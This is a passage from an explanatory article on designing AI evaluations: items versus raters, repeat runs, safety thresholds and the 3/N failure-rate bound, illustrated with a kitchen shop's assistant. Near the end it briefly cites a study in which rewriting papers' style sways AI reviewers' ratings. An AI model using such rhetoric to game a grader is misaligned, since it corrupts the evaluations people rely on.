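By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that using fewer items with as many as 100 responses each can make a comparison between two models more reproducible. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, present a Google framework for finding the best balance between the number of items and the number of ratings per item. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the usual three to five raters per item are often too few and at least ten are needed, though about 1,000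 ratings in total can be enough if the evaluator divides them well.

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies measure. Comparing a model with the majority's opinion requires many items and few raters for each, while testing whether it reflects the range of opinions requires many raters for each item, because one person's rating can't show how much people disagree. If 60% of people find a joke offensive and 40% don't, a single rating will make it look as if everyone agrees.

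The simple formula also fails when the same few people rate everything. If one of them is unusually strict, adding items doesn't average out their strictness. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for how individual raters behave across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 on a set of comments rated for toxicity. On DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, it rose from 40 to 100 for one measure.

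The kitchen shop's notes define a correct answer fairly clearly, so the shop needs many emails more than it needs many people to mark the replies. One person could mark most of the replies, and a second could mark a sample of 50 to check that they both read the notes in the same way.

### Matching the plan to the decision

The run counts in the next table are starting points for a test about as noisy as the kitchen shop's, where the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

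| Purpose | Items and runs | What else to repeat | How to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick prompt change | Both prompts on the same 200 items, three runs each; seven each if a 2-point gain matters | Nothing, but use the same grader for both | Adopt the new prompt if the paired gain is more than two standard errors |
| Published comparison | About 1,000 items, two or three runs of each model | The grading, with a second grader; for agents, also the harness | Publish the paired difference with a standard error that covers the choice of items |
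| Safety threshold | As many different items as possible, with extra runs where a single failure would be serious | Graders, a second team, and human reading of transcripts, including passes | Pass only if the whole confidence interval is on the safe side |
| Monitoring | Five baseline runs over several days, then one run per week or month | The grading of saved answers after an alarm | Repeat the run at once if the score crosses the alarm threshold |

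Safety thresholds for rare failures require the most items. If a model gives no dangerous answers on N independent items, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/N. A model with no failures on 200 items could therefore still fail on 1.5% of similar items, and lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 items. Running the same 200 items 15 times also gives 3,000 answers, but it shows only that the model is safe on those 200.

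One run is enough when no plausible amount of noise could change the decision. If the shop needs a score of 75% and its first run gives 95%, a second run would waste money, as long as somebody has read some of the replies to check the harness and the grader. The same is true of a 10-point gain on SWE-bench Verified. A single run also gives a valid standard error for performance on new items, √(p(1 − p)/N), because its results already include noise from both the choice of items and the randomness of the replies.

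One run can also be enough when the result is an average over many items. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) measured how rewriting a paper in a different style changes a model reviewer's ratings. The researchers estimated 12 such effects using one review per paper and again using the average of three. The two estimates differed by 0.04 rating points on average and by less than 0.1 at most. The researchers needed this check to justify using one review per paper in the main study, which let them include more reviewer models and more kinds of rewriting.
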